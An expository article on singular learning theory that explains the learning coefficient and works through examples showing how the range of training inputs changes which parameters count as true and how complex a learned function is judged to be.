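# How the range of training inputs changes the complexity that singular learning theory assigns to a learned function

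## What the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies how models with redundant parameters, including neural networks, learn from data. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed it from the end of the 1990s, using tools from algebraic geometry. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how complex a learned solution is for a given model, with lower values meaning simpler solutions. The coefficient is defined using an error averaged over the training inputs. Two networks may give the same answers on every input that can occur in training but different answers elsewhere. Whether one counts as simpler than the other depends on how the theory defines error and the volume of good parameters.

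### Excess loss and true parameters

A model is a family of functions f(x, w), one for each setting w of its d parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The parameters range over a bounded set W. The prior φ(w) is a probability density on W that describes how plausible each setting is before any data are observed. Training inputs are drawn from the input distribution q(x). Its support is the set of inputs it can produce (for continuous inputs, the smallest closed set with probability 1). Training never includes inputs off the support.

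The simplest case is regression with Gaussian noise of variance one, which Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) use for neural networks in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. An input x comes from q(x), and the output is y = g(x) + noise, where g is the true function. The model with parameter w has the same form, with f(x, w) in place of g(x). The loss of w on a pair (x, y) is the negative log of the probability density that w assigns to y, which equals ½‖y − f(x, w)‖² plus a constant.

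The excess loss K(w) is the average amount by which the loss of w exceeds the loss of the truth. Substitute g(x) + noise for y and expand the square. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term averages to nothing, and what remains is

K(w) = ½ ∫ ‖f(x, w) − g(x)‖² q(x) dx.

This is half the squared error, averaged over the input distribution. For other kinds of model, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between truth and model, again averaged over q(x). This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training estimates how outputs depend on inputs but does not estimate q(x) itself, as Watanabe (2024) notes for regression in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*.

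The true parameters, written W0, are those with K(w) = 0, which means they match the truth on the support. If at least one exists, the truth is realizable by the model. Realizability holds by construction when researchers generate the training labels from a network of the same architecture, but it is doubtful for real data. A more general version of the theory replaces the true parameters with those of lowest loss, and requires an extra condition on how much the loss fluctuates from one data point to the next. Realizable truths satisfy that condition automatically.

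### Volume near the true parameters

Classical statistics deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example: if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can change freely without affecting the output. For feedforward networks with ReLU activation, Murfet and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. A regular model has a single true parameter, whereas the true parameters of such a network generally form curves and surfaces, which may cross one another.

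Counting parameters therefore overstates how tightly the data pin down a solution. Watanabe's replacement is to ask how much room there is near W0. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks according to the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

provided that K is an analytic function of the parameters. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, at least 1, is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, also writes λ as the limit of log V(ε) / log ε and reads it as a generalized dimension. A reading in terms of information comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*: when m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a good parameter each time the tolerated error halves.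 A low coefficient means that good parameters stay plentiful as the standard rises.

The learning coefficient λ can be worked out by hand for small models. One example is f(x, w) = wx, with a single weight w between −1 and 1, a uniform prior, a true function that is zero everywhere, and inputs whose average square is 2. Then K(w) = w². The weights satisfying w² ≤ ε form the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2√ε, so the volume scales as ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. This is a regular model with one parameter. In any regular model with d parameters, the set where K(w) ≤ ε is close to an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

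Now split the weight in two, so that f(x; a, b) = abx, with a and b each between −1 and 1. The excess loss becomes a²b². It vanishes whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the true parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. The condition a²b² ≤ ε is the same as |ab| ≤ δ with δ = √ε. In the quarter of the square where a and b are both positive, every b qualifies as long as a is below δ, which contributes an area of δ. For larger a, only values of b up to δ/a qualify, and integrating δ/a from δ to 1 gives δ log(1/δ). The four quarters together have area

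4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent is still 1/2, although the model now has two parameters and a regular model with two parameters would have exponent 1. The logarithm comes from the crossing and gives multiplicity m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the near-true region of a²b² fills about 5.6 per cent of the square. For the regular loss a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, which fills about 0.008 per cent of the same square.

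In mild cases, λ is half the number of effective parameters. If K looks locally like a sum of d′ squares, with the other d − d′ directions free, then λ = d′/2. Carroll explains in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* that this way of counting fails at worse singularities. All the second derivatives of K = a²b² vanish at the origin, so the count there would be zero, even though moving away from the origin in most directions changes the function. Higher powers can also make the number of effective parameters fractional. For K(w) = w⁴, the near-true interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, which corresponds to half a parameter.

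"Simpler" in this theory always means simpler for a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter family, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where w runs from 0 to 1, f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is the true function, the excess loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶ and the learning coefficient λ is 1/16. If f₁ is the true function, the excess loss near w = 1 is proportional to (1 − w)² and λ is 1/2. The lookup table has the lower coefficient, so it counts as simpler for this model, though it is more complicated by ordinary standards. Lau and colleagues regard the example as contrived and conjecture that in real networks the coefficient may track something less tied to the architecture.

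Exact values of the learning coefficient are hard to obtain. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found them for reduced-rank regression, and Aoyagi found them for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Aoyagi also derived exact values for some three-layer networks, including a case with ReLU activations, but only upper bounds for others. For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling parameters near a trained solution. Lau and colleagues found that such estimates closely matched the exact values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

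### Free energy and the posterior

The learning coefficient matters for learning because volume affects probability. A Bayesian learner starts from the prior and reweights every parameter w by the probability that w assigns to the training data, which gives the posterior. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the data, so it is low when the model and prior together predicted the data well.

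A rough calculation shows how λ enters. After n training examples, and relative to the truth, parameter w contributes a factor of about e^(−nK(w)) to that average. The factor is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible where K(w) is far above it. The average is therefore roughly V(1/n), the volume of parameters within 1/n of the truth, and this is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion,

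F = n·L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where L(w₀) is the average loss of a true parameter on the n training examples. The full proof has to handle the randomness of the data near the singularities, which the rough calculation ignores. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians have long used to compare models. In a singular model λ takes the place of d/2 and can be far smaller.

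The same argument applies locally. If no parameter in a small closed ball around w* has lower loss than w*, the local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the volume exponent computed inside that ball only. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local coefficient among the true parameters. For the local expansion to hold, Lau and colleagues also require that no parameter in the ball with the same loss as w* have a lower coefficient. In practice, this means choosing a ball small enough to exclude nearby singularities with lower coefficients.

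Each local coefficient is defined at a parameter, so a function computed by several parameters can have several coefficients. The model f(x; a, b) = ab²x computes the zero function both where a = 0 and where b = 0. With the zero function as truth and the same inputs as before, K = a²b⁴. At a point with a = 0 and b not zero, K behaves like a² and the local coefficient is 1/2. At a point with b = 0 and a not zero, K behaves like b⁴ and the coefficient is 1/4. The natural measure of a function's complexity is the lowest coefficient among the parameters that compute it, because the parameters with that coefficient come to hold most of the function's posterior probability.

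Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write out what the local expansion implies for two competing solutions, A and B. The logarithm of the posterior odds of A over B is

n·(L(B) − L(A)) + (λ(B) − λ(A))·log n,

up to terms of order log log n. The first term compares accuracy on the training data and the second compares complexity. If A and B are both true parameters, the first term is exactly zero, because the two make identical predictions on every input that training can supply. The odds then grow roughly as n raised to the power λ(B) − λ(A), and the posterior comes to favour the solution with the lower coefficient. If the coefficients are equal too, the multiplicities and the constants decide, and the constants do not grow with n.

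A one-parameter example shows how quickly the posterior odds come to favor a parameter with a lower coefficient. Let K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, with a uniform prior on the interval from −2 to 2. The true parameters are w = −1, with local coefficient 1/2, and w = 1, with local coefficient 1/4. At a tolerance of 1/10,000, the near-true interval around w = 1 is about 28 times as long as the one around w = −1. At a tolerance of one in a hundred million, it is about 280 times as long. These ratios are close to the posterior odds after ten thousand and a hundred million examples, so the odds grow slowly when the coefficients differ by 1/4. The differences between large networks can be much bigger, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by n, the number of examples.

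When two regions of parameter space differ in accuracy as well as complexity, the complexity term can outweigh the accuracy term at first but not later, since it grows only as log n while the accuracy term grows as n. Watanabe describes the result as a jump, in which most of the posterior moves abruptly from one region to another as data accumulate.

These theorems describe Bayesian learning. Practitioners train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single parameter setting in the direction that lowers the training loss. Nobody has proved that this setting ends up where the posterior is concentrated. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present applying the theory to these networks as a proposed extension with experimental support, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between gradient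 descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis.

### Generalization error

Watanabe's other main theorem ties the learning coefficient to performance on new data. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. Its generalization error is the excess loss of this averaged prediction on fresh examples. When the truth is realizable, the expected error over possible training sets is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. After 100,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 parameters, which has λ = 500, would have an expected error of about 0.005, compared with about 0.001 for a singular model of the same size with λ = 100. If the learner instead uses the single best-fitting parameter, the error still falls as 1/n, but Murfet and colleagues note that in singular models the constant is generally larger than λ.

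The fresh examples in this theorem come from the same input distribution as the training data. The error is an integral over q(x), just as K(w) is, so it gives no weight to inputs off the support. If both networks in the opening question match the truth on every possible training input, each has zero error by this measure, whatever it does elsewhere. Watanabe's 2022 review refers to separate work for the case where training and test inputs follow different distributions. Levine likewise notes that a held-out test from the training distribution cannot distinguish two mechanisms that agree on that distribution.

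## How the input distribution decides which parameters count as true

### Agreement on the support

The excess loss K(w) averages the squared difference between f(x, w) and the truth g(x), so it is zero only if the two are equal for almost every input, meaning all inputs outside some set of probability zero. The true parameters W0 are therefore those whose functions match g on almost every input that training can supply.

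When f and g are continuous in x, w is a true parameter exactly when f(x, w) = g(x) at every point of the support. Suppose they differ at one such point. By continuity, they also differ throughout a small neighbourhood of it. That neighbourhood has positive probability, since otherwise a closed set smaller than the support would hold all the probability. K(w) is therefore positive, so w is not a true parameter.

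In *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, Watanabe (2009) places the difference f(x, w) − g(x) in a function space where two functions count as the same if they differ only on inputs of probability zero. This excludes behaviour outside the support of the input distribution q(x) before the first theorem. The paper's Fisher information matrix is also an average over q(x), with entries ∫ ∂ᵢf · ∂ⱼf q(x) dx, where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th parameter. Whether this matrix is degenerate can therefore depend on the input distribution as well as the model.

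When one support lies inside another and the true function g is the same on both, a parameter that matches g on the larger support also matches it on the smaller one. Narrowing the support can therefore add true parameters but cannot remove any. The effect on the learning coefficient needs a separate argument, because the coefficient also depends on how much volume lies close to W0.

### Two comparisons of volume

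If one excess loss is never more than a constant c times another, then every parameter where the second loss is below ε has a first loss below cε. The set of nearly true parameters under the second loss therefore lies inside the corresponding set under the first, and its volume is no larger. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, states the resulting rules for general analytic functions and credits the rule for a one-sided bound to Watanabe. These rules give two facts about input distributions.

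The first concerns reweighting. Let q′ be a second input distribution that satisfies c₁q(x) ≤ q′(x) ≤ c₂q(x) for two positive constants, and let K′ and V′ be its excess loss and volume function. Multiplying the inequality by the squared difference and integrating gives c₁K(w) ≤ K′(w) ≤ c₂K(w). Every w with K(w) ≤ ε/c₂ then has K′(w) ≤ ε, and every w with K′(w) ≤ ε has K(w) ≤ ε/c₁. In terms of volume,

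V(ε/c₂) ≤ V′(ε) ≤ V(ε/c₁).

Dividing ε by a constant changes the factor in front of ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) but not the exponents. V′ lies between two functions that shrink at the same rate, so it has the same learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. The argument also works inside a small ball around one true parameter, so the local learning coefficients are equal too.

If half the training inputs come from one source and half from another, and the proportions change to 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the density at each input is multiplied by a factor between 0.02 and 1.98, but the coefficient stays the same. The two mixtures can still behave differently when data is limited.

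Widening the input distribution from q to q′ cannot lower the learning coefficient λ. Suppose that q′(x) ≥ c·q(x) for some positive c, so that q′ keeps a share of the old distribution and may place the remaining probability anywhere. Then K′(w) ≥ c·K(w), and so V′(ε) ≤ V(ε/c). The new volume shrinks at least as fast as the old one as ε → 0, which means λ′ ≥ λ. The same holds locally at any parameter that remains true under q′. If the two coefficients are equal, the multiplicity cannot increase. New inputs can rule out neighbouring parameters, but they cannot readmit any that the old inputs ruled out.

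The requirement that q′ keep a fixed share of q everywhere is necessary. Take f(x, w) = ReLU(x − 1 + w), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and zero otherwise. Let w range from 0 to 1, let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the true function be zero. The only true parameter is w = 0, and a small positive w gives the wrong answer only on inputs within w of x = 1. For uniform inputs, K = w³/6 and λ = 1/3. For inputs with density 2(1 − x), which has the same support, K = w⁴/12 and λ = 1/4. The values of λ differ because the second density falls to zero at x = 1, where parameters near w = 0 give wrong answers.

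Both comparisons also require the true function to be realizable. Suppose the model can only output a constant w, the true function is g(x) = x, and the inputs are 0 and 1. The best constant is the probability of input 1, so raising that probability from one half to three quarters moves the best parameter from 0.5 to 0.75. The coefficients under the two distributions then can't be compared at a shared best parameter. For real data, where realizability is doubtful, input frequencies can therefore matter even when the support stays the same.

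### Two inputs that always agree

Widening the support can change both W0 and the coefficient, as in a linear model with two weights. Let f(x, w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let the true function be g(x) = x₁, and let each input have mean zero and mean square one.

Suppose first that x₁ = x₂ in every training example. The difference between model and truth is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x₁, so

K(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a true parameter. The nearly true parameters form a strip around the line with width proportional to √ε, so the local coefficient is 1/2 at every point on the line. The line includes (1, 0), which copies the first input, and (0, 1), which copies the second. On the input (1, −1), which never appears in training, (1, 0) outputs 1 and (0, 1) outputs −1.

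Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ vary independently. The cross term averages to zero, and

K(w) = ½((w₁ − 1)² + w₂²).

When the two inputs vary independently, the only true parameter is (1, 0). The nearly true parameters fill a disc of area 2πε, so the coefficient at (1, 0) rises from 1/2 to 1. The parameter (0, 1) now has an excess loss of 1, so it is no longer in W0. The entries of the Fisher matrix are the averages of xᵢxⱼ. If the inputs always agree, all four entries are 1, so the matrix is degenerate and the family of functions is singular. With independent inputs, the matrix is the identity and the same family is regular.

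The coefficient changes abruptly between these cases. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, the nearly true parameters fill an ellipse of area 2πε/√(1 − ρ²), where ε is the tolerance. At ρ = 0.99 this area is about seven times as large as at ρ = 0, but it is still proportional to ε, so the coefficient is still 1. The coefficient drops to 1/2 only at ρ = 1 (or at ρ = −1, where one input is always minus the other).

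*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a general reason for this jump. For a class of singular models, the coefficient depends on whether certain random variables are linearly independent, and it can be calculated without averaging. These variables are the lowest-order terms in the Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an example's true probability to its probability under the model. In the linear model, they are the noise times x₁ and the noise times x₂, up to sign. They are linearly dependent when x₁ always equals x₂ and linearly independent when exceptions have any positive probability.

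Under Kurumadani's conditions, the local coefficient is ½(r + (d − r)/m), where d is the number of parameters, r is the rank of the Fisher matrix, and m (not the multiplicity) is the order at which the remaining d − r parameters first affect the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose we change the linear example to f(x, w) = w₁x₁ + w₂²x₂, with a true function of zero. With independent inputs, K = ½(w₁² + w₂⁴), and at the origin r = 1 and m = 2, so the coefficient is 3/4. With x₁ = x₂, K becomes ½(w₁ + w₂²)². The true parameters now form a parabola, the formula's independence condition fails, and the coefficient is 1/2.

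Real datasets can contain such ties. If one pixel is black in every training image and black is coded as zero, the first-layer weights attached to that pixel have no effect on K, so they can take any value in a true parameter.

### A ReLU unit that never switches on

In the linear example the support was a line in a plane, with no area. For ReLU networks the support can affect the coefficient even when it contains a whole interval. Consider a single unit with three free weights,

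f(x; v, a, b) = v·ReLU(ax + b),

and a true function of zero. At a = 1 and b = −2 the unit computes v·ReLU(x − 2), which is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with slope v.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on (−1, 1). If a stays within 0.1 of 1 and b within 0.1 of −2, then ax + b is less than 1.1 − 1.9 = −0.8 for every input, and the unit never switches on. All parameters in this box are true, whatever the value of v, so the volume of nearly true parameters does not shrink as ε falls, and the local coefficient is 0. The definition by volume still applies here, but Watanabe's theorem never gives this value, because it assumes that K is analytic, and an analytic function cannot vanish on an open set without vanishing on the whole connected region around it.

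When the inputs are instead uniform on (−3, 3), the unit is active between 2 and 3. The excess loss at v = 1 is now 1/36, so this parameter is no longer true, though the parameter with v = 0 still is. Near that parameter, K equals v² times a continuous function of a and b that is close to 1/36, so K lies between two constant multiples of v² and the local coefficient is 1/2. Widening the input range has removed the true parameters with v ≠ 0 from this region and raised the coefficient at v = 0 from 0 to 1/2.

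Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, uses the same effect to compute coefficients for three-layer ReLU networks. The method divides the input space into regions according to which hidden units are active, and only regions with positive volume contribute to K. Aoyagi's example is the network

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1)

with positive inputs. The second unit can never switch on, so Aoyagi removes it before calculating.

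The first unit has four parameters: two input weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. Doubling the outgoing weight and halving the other three leaves the function unchanged, so only three directions in parameter space affect the output, and the unit contributes 3/2 to the local coefficient. The second unit contributes nothing while the inputs are positive. If x₁ and x₂ range from −3 to 3 instead, the second unit switches on wherever x₁ + x₂ is below −1 and contributes another 3/2, which doubles the local coefficient at the same parameter to 3.

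### Models that are analytic in the input

For another large class of models, those that are analytic in the input x, extending the range of a continuous input does not change which parameters count as true. A function is analytic in x if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, sine, tanh and the swish activation x/(1 + e^(−x)) are analytic, and so are networks built from them. By the identity theorem, an analytic function on a connected domain is zero everywhere if it is zero on some nonempty open set.

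If the model f(x, w) and the true function g(x) are both analytic in x, so is their difference. When the support of the input distribution contains an open set, such as a short interval, a true parameter makes this difference zero on that set and therefore on the whole domain. All such supports give the same set of true parameters, W0. For example, a tanh network that exactly matches an analytic true function between −1 and 1 also matches it between 100 and 101.

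The coefficient is the same too, but this takes more work. Begin with a single input and a difference that is a polynomial in x,

f(x, w) − g(x) = h₀(w) + h₁(w)x + … + h_H(w)x^H.

Squaring and averaging gives K(w) = ½ Σ hᵢ(w)hⱼ(w)Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ is the average of x^(i+j) over the inputs. M is positive definite unless some nonzero polynomial of degree H or less is zero at almost every input. If M is positive definite, K(w) is at least half the smallest eigenvalue of M times the sum h₀² + … + h_H², and at most half the largest eigenvalue times the same sum. The sum does not depend on q(x), and by the first volume comparison it has the same learning coefficient as K. Aoyagi proves this lemma for any number of inputs and any continuous positive density on a region.

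The proof also works for some discrete inputs. Let f = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², and let the true function be zero. If the inputs are −1 and 1 with equal probability, x² is always 1, so K = ½((w₀ + w₂)² + w₁²) and the coefficient is 1. Adding the input 0 separates w₀ from w₂ and raises the coefficient to 3/2. Further inputs don't change the coefficient, because a quadratic that is zero at three points is zero everywhere.

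A general analytic function has infinitely many Taylor coefficients in x, and a sum of infinitely many squares would need separate treatment, but algebra reduces it to a finite sum. The ideal generated by a list of functions of w is the set of all sums of those functions multiplied by analytic functions. Near any parameter, finitely many of the Taylor coefficients generate the same ideal as all of them. Aoyagi cites this fact, called the Noetherian property, to extend the lemma to analytic functions.

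The argument can be filled in as follows. Choose a shortest list h₁, …, h_J of Taylor coefficients that generates the ideal near a true parameter w*, and write

f(x, w) − g(x) = h₁(w)c₁(x, w) + … + h_J(w)c_J(x, w).

The list has no redundant members, so the functions c₁, …, c_J are linearly independent as functions of x at w = w*. By the identity theorem, no nonzero combination of them vanishes on an open set. So if the support of the input distribution contains an open set, the matrix of averages of cᵢcⱼ is positive definite at w* and, by continuity, close to it. K again lies between constant multiples of h₁² + … + h_J², and the input distribution affects only the constants.

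The choice of generators does not affect the exponent. Lin shows that if two finite lists generate the same ideal, each list's sum of squares is at most a constant times the other's, so the two have equal exponents by the volume comparison. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) relies on the same result.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, also by Kurumadani, applies the identity theorem to networks with one hidden layer. The paper's upper bounds require certain functions of the input to be linearly independent. They are independent if the activation is analytic but not a polynomial, the input density is positive near the origin, and the true hidden units have nonzero weight vectors, no two of which are equal or opposite. The paper leaves discrete inputs and inputs confined to a thin set for separate study.

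A network with two tanh units shows what can happen in those cases. Let

f(x, w) = v₁tanh(a₁x) + v₂tanh(a₂x),

let the true function be zero, and consider the parameter with a₁ = a₂ = 0, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2. The Taylor coefficients are multiples of v₁a₁ + v₂a₂, v₁a₁³ + v₂a₂³ and so on. Write u for the first of these. When u is zero, a₁ is close to −2a₂, and the second expression is close to −8a₂³ + 2a₂³ = −6a₂³. If the inputs fill any interval, K is therefore comparable to u² + a₂⁶. The nearly true parameters have u up to about √ε and a₂ up to about ε^(1/6), so the coefficient is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

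If the only training input is x = 1, a single condition remains, v₁tanh(a₁) + v₂tanh(a₂) = 0, and the coefficient is 1/2. Many pairs of nonzero weights satisfy this condition but give nonzero outputs at other inputs. Adding the input x = 2 restores the cubic term and the coefficient of 2/3, so two inputs give the same coefficient as a continuous range at this parameter. For any analytic model, some finite set of inputs is likewise enough near a given true parameter, but the number needed depends on the network.

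All these results for analytic models describe the limit as ε goes to zero. A smooth activation can approximate ReLU so closely that this limit is impractical to reach. For example, if the inactive unit uses the steep swish function z/(1 + e^(−10z)) instead of ReLU(z), and the inputs are uniform on (−1, 1) as before, then at v = 1 the unit gives a tiny nonzero output on every training input. This parameter is therefore not true, and the coefficient at v = 0 is 1/2 on both the narrow and wide ranges. But the excess loss at v = 1 is only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so a Bayesian learner would need tens of billions of examples before the difference noticeably affected its posterior.

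### Discrete inputs

Language models take strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input. The possible strings of a given maximum length form a finite set, so the support never contains an open set and the identity theorem does not apply. The coefficient can therefore depend on which strings occur, even for a network with smooth activations.

The simplest case is a model with a separate weight for each token, f(x, w) = w_x. Only tokens with positive probability contribute to K, and each adds a squared term, so the coefficient is k/2 if k tokens can occur. Language models usually store a separate vector of weights for each token, and the input vector of a token that never appears in training can take any value without changing K.

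In most networks different inputs share weights, so a new input doesn't necessarily change the learning coefficient. Lin proves that for a model with finitely many outcomes, each with positive true probability, the coefficient depends only on the ideal generated by the differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, so the same reasoning applies separately to each string that can occur. A newly possible string adds its own differences to the generators. If those differences already belong to the ideal near a true parameter, the local coefficient there stays the same. Otherwise the coefficient may rise, and the parameter may drop out of W0, the set of true parameters.

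The linear model with x₁ = x₂ shows both outcomes. If the only training input is (1, 1), the model differs from the truth x₁ by w₁ + w₂ − 1. At the input (2, 2), the difference is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so adding that input leaves the true parameters and their learning coefficients unchanged. At (1, 0), the difference is w₁ − 1, which is not a multiple of w₁ + w₂ − 1. Adding that input shrinks the line of true parameters to the point w = (1, 0), where the learning coefficient rises to 1.

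For realizable truths, extending the support can change the coefficient in two situations: when the original support contains no open set, as with tied, finite or discrete inputs, and when the model is not analytic in its inputs, as with ReLU networks. Neither situation guarantees a change, as the quadratic and the two tanh units show.

### Should complexity depend on an unknown distribution?

Classical learning theory has measures of complexity that do not depend on the data distribution. The best known is the VC dimension, which, for a class of yes-or-no classifiers, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Redundant parameters do not increase it, because it depends only on which labellings the class can produce. Kurumadani stresses that the learning coefficient, by contrast, requires a model, a prior and a true distribution. One objection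 is that a complexity measure meant to predict how well a model will generalize should not depend on the distribution that the learner is trying to discover.

Estimating the true function first and then computing the coefficient does not solve the problem, because the coefficient is not a continuous function of the true distribution, as Drton and Plummer (2013) point out in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. For the model f(x, w) = w²x, the coefficient is 1/4 if the true function is zero and 1/2 if the true function is cx for any positive c, however small. An estimate of c from noisy data will rarely be exactly zero, so the calculation could return 1/2 even when the right answer is 1/4.

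A complexity measure that ignores the input distribution has to cover the worst case. Bounds based on the VC dimension hold for every distribution, but they become useless once the VC dimension exceeds the number of training examples. A network that can fit every labelling of its n training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n. Large networks can fit random labels in this way, yet networks of the same kind generalize well when trained on natural labels. A number that depends only on the class of functions is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

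Like the learning coefficient, the VC dimension depends on which inputs are allowed. Classifiers that output the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ have a VC dimension of 2 in the plane, but only 1 if all inputs satisfy x₁ = x₂. The learning coefficient of the linear model falls from 1 to 1/2 under the same restriction. By the reweighting result, changing how often each input occurs does not change the coefficient of a realizable truth, as long as the density changes only by bounded factors. Unlike the VC dimension, however, the learning coefficient also depends on the true function.

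Statisticians can also estimate the generalization error from the training data, without knowing the true distribution. Watanabe shows that in regression the expected generalization error equals, up to terms smaller than 1/n, the expected value of the product of the training error and 1 + 2βV/(nN). Here n is the number of examples, N is the number of outputs, and β is an inverse temperature, which is 1 for ordinary Bayesian learning. V measures how much the predictions on the training inputs vary across the posterior.

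Sampling estimates of the coefficient itself also need only the training data. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, divide the log-likelihood by log n before sampling, measure the average rise in total training loss over the sampled parameters, and divide that rise by log n.

These methods answer the objection for new inputs from the training distribution, although a sceptic could argue that a held-out test set measures generalization to those inputs more directly. Neither the formula nor the estimator can assess generalization to inputs outside that distribution's support, because both use only losses or predictions on training inputs.

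## When functions that agree in training get equal or unequal complexity

Two functions that give the same outputs on every training input may or may not be equally complex, depending on what "the complexity of a function" means. In singular learning theory the phrase can refer to three different numbers.

The global coefficient describes the whole parameter space. Two candidate truths that agree on the support define the same excess loss K(w), so they have the same global coefficient.

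The local coefficient describes a single parameter. Two parameters that both match the truth on the support can have different local coefficients. The global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among all the true parameters.

The last of the three numbers, the function's lowest coefficient, is the lowest local coefficient among all the parameters that compute the function on every input, including those off the support. K(w) still averages over training inputs only, but which parameters compute the function also depends on its behaviour off the support. Two functions that agree in training but not elsewhere therefore have separate sets of parameters, and their lowest coefficients can differ.

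### A model with two inputs

All three numbers are easy to calculate in a model with only two possible inputs, A and B. It has two parameters, a between −1/2 and 3/2 and b between −1/2 and 1/2, with a uniform prior. The outputs are

f(A) = a(a − 1)² and f(B) = a(1 + b).

Training shows only A, and the true output there is 0. With the same noise as before, the excess loss is

K = ½a²(a − 1)⁴.

K is zero when a = 0 or a = 1. Since b does not appear in K, the true parameters form two line segments. The output on B is 0 everywhere on the segment a = 0. On the segment a = 1, the output on B is 1 + b, which takes every value from 0.5 to 1.5.

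Near a = 1, the factor a² is close to 1, so K is close to ½(a − 1)⁴, and K ≤ ε requires a to be within (2ε)^(1/4) of 1. Since b can take any value, the nearly true parameters fill a strip whose area is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the local coefficient is 1/4. Near a = 0, the factor (a − 1)⁴ is close to 1, so K is close to ½a². Here a must be within (2ε)^(1/2) of 0, so the local coefficient is 1/2.

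The global coefficient is the smaller of the two, 1/4. The function that outputs 0 on both inputs has the segment a = 0 as its parameter settings, so its lowest coefficient is 1/2. The function that outputs 0 on A and 1 on B has only one parameter setting, a = 1 and b = 0, and its lowest coefficient is 1/4. The functions that output 0.7 or 1.3 on B also have a lowest coefficient of 1/4. These three functions are equally complex, and all count as simpler than the function that outputs 0 on both inputs.

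The posterior comes to favour the segment a = 1. Each parameter keeps a weight of about e^(−nK) after n examples, so the weight near each segment is an integral over a:

- near a = 1, ∫ e^(−nt⁴/2) dt ≈ 2.16 n^(−1/4), where t = a − 1;
- near a = 0, ∫ e^(−na²/2) da ≈ 2.51 n^(−1/2).

The odds of a ≈ 1 over a ≈ 0 are the ratio of the two, about 0.86 n^(1/4). This is about 8.6 at n = 10,000 and about 27 at n = 1,000,000.

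This calculation assumes that the noise in the training labels averages exactly zero. In practice, the noise multiplies the odds by a random factor that does not grow with n. The odds are about 1.01 n^(1/4) if the average label is one standard error above zero, and about 0.36 n^(1/4) if it is one standard error below. They are lower in the second case because f(A) is never negative near a = 1 and so cannot fit a negative average.

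The coefficient of 1/4 also requires f(A) to have an exact double root at a = 1. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob warns that almost any small error in a model of the loss destroys such a singularity. If f(A) is really a((a − 1)² − 0.01), the double root splits into two single roots at 0.9 and 1.1, each with coefficient 1/2, and the odds tend to about 10 instead of growing without limit. If f(A) is a((a − 1)² + 0.01), no parameter near a = 1 is true. The lowest excess loss there is about 0.00005, so a million examples are enough to move almost the entire posterior to a = 0. The coefficients therefore describe a real system only down to the tolerance at which its loss still has the assumed shape.

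### Adding the second input to training

Now let training include B as well, with each input appearing half the time. The excess loss becomes

K = ¼a²(a − 1)⁴ + ¼(a(1 + b) − g(B))²,

where g(B) is the true output on B.

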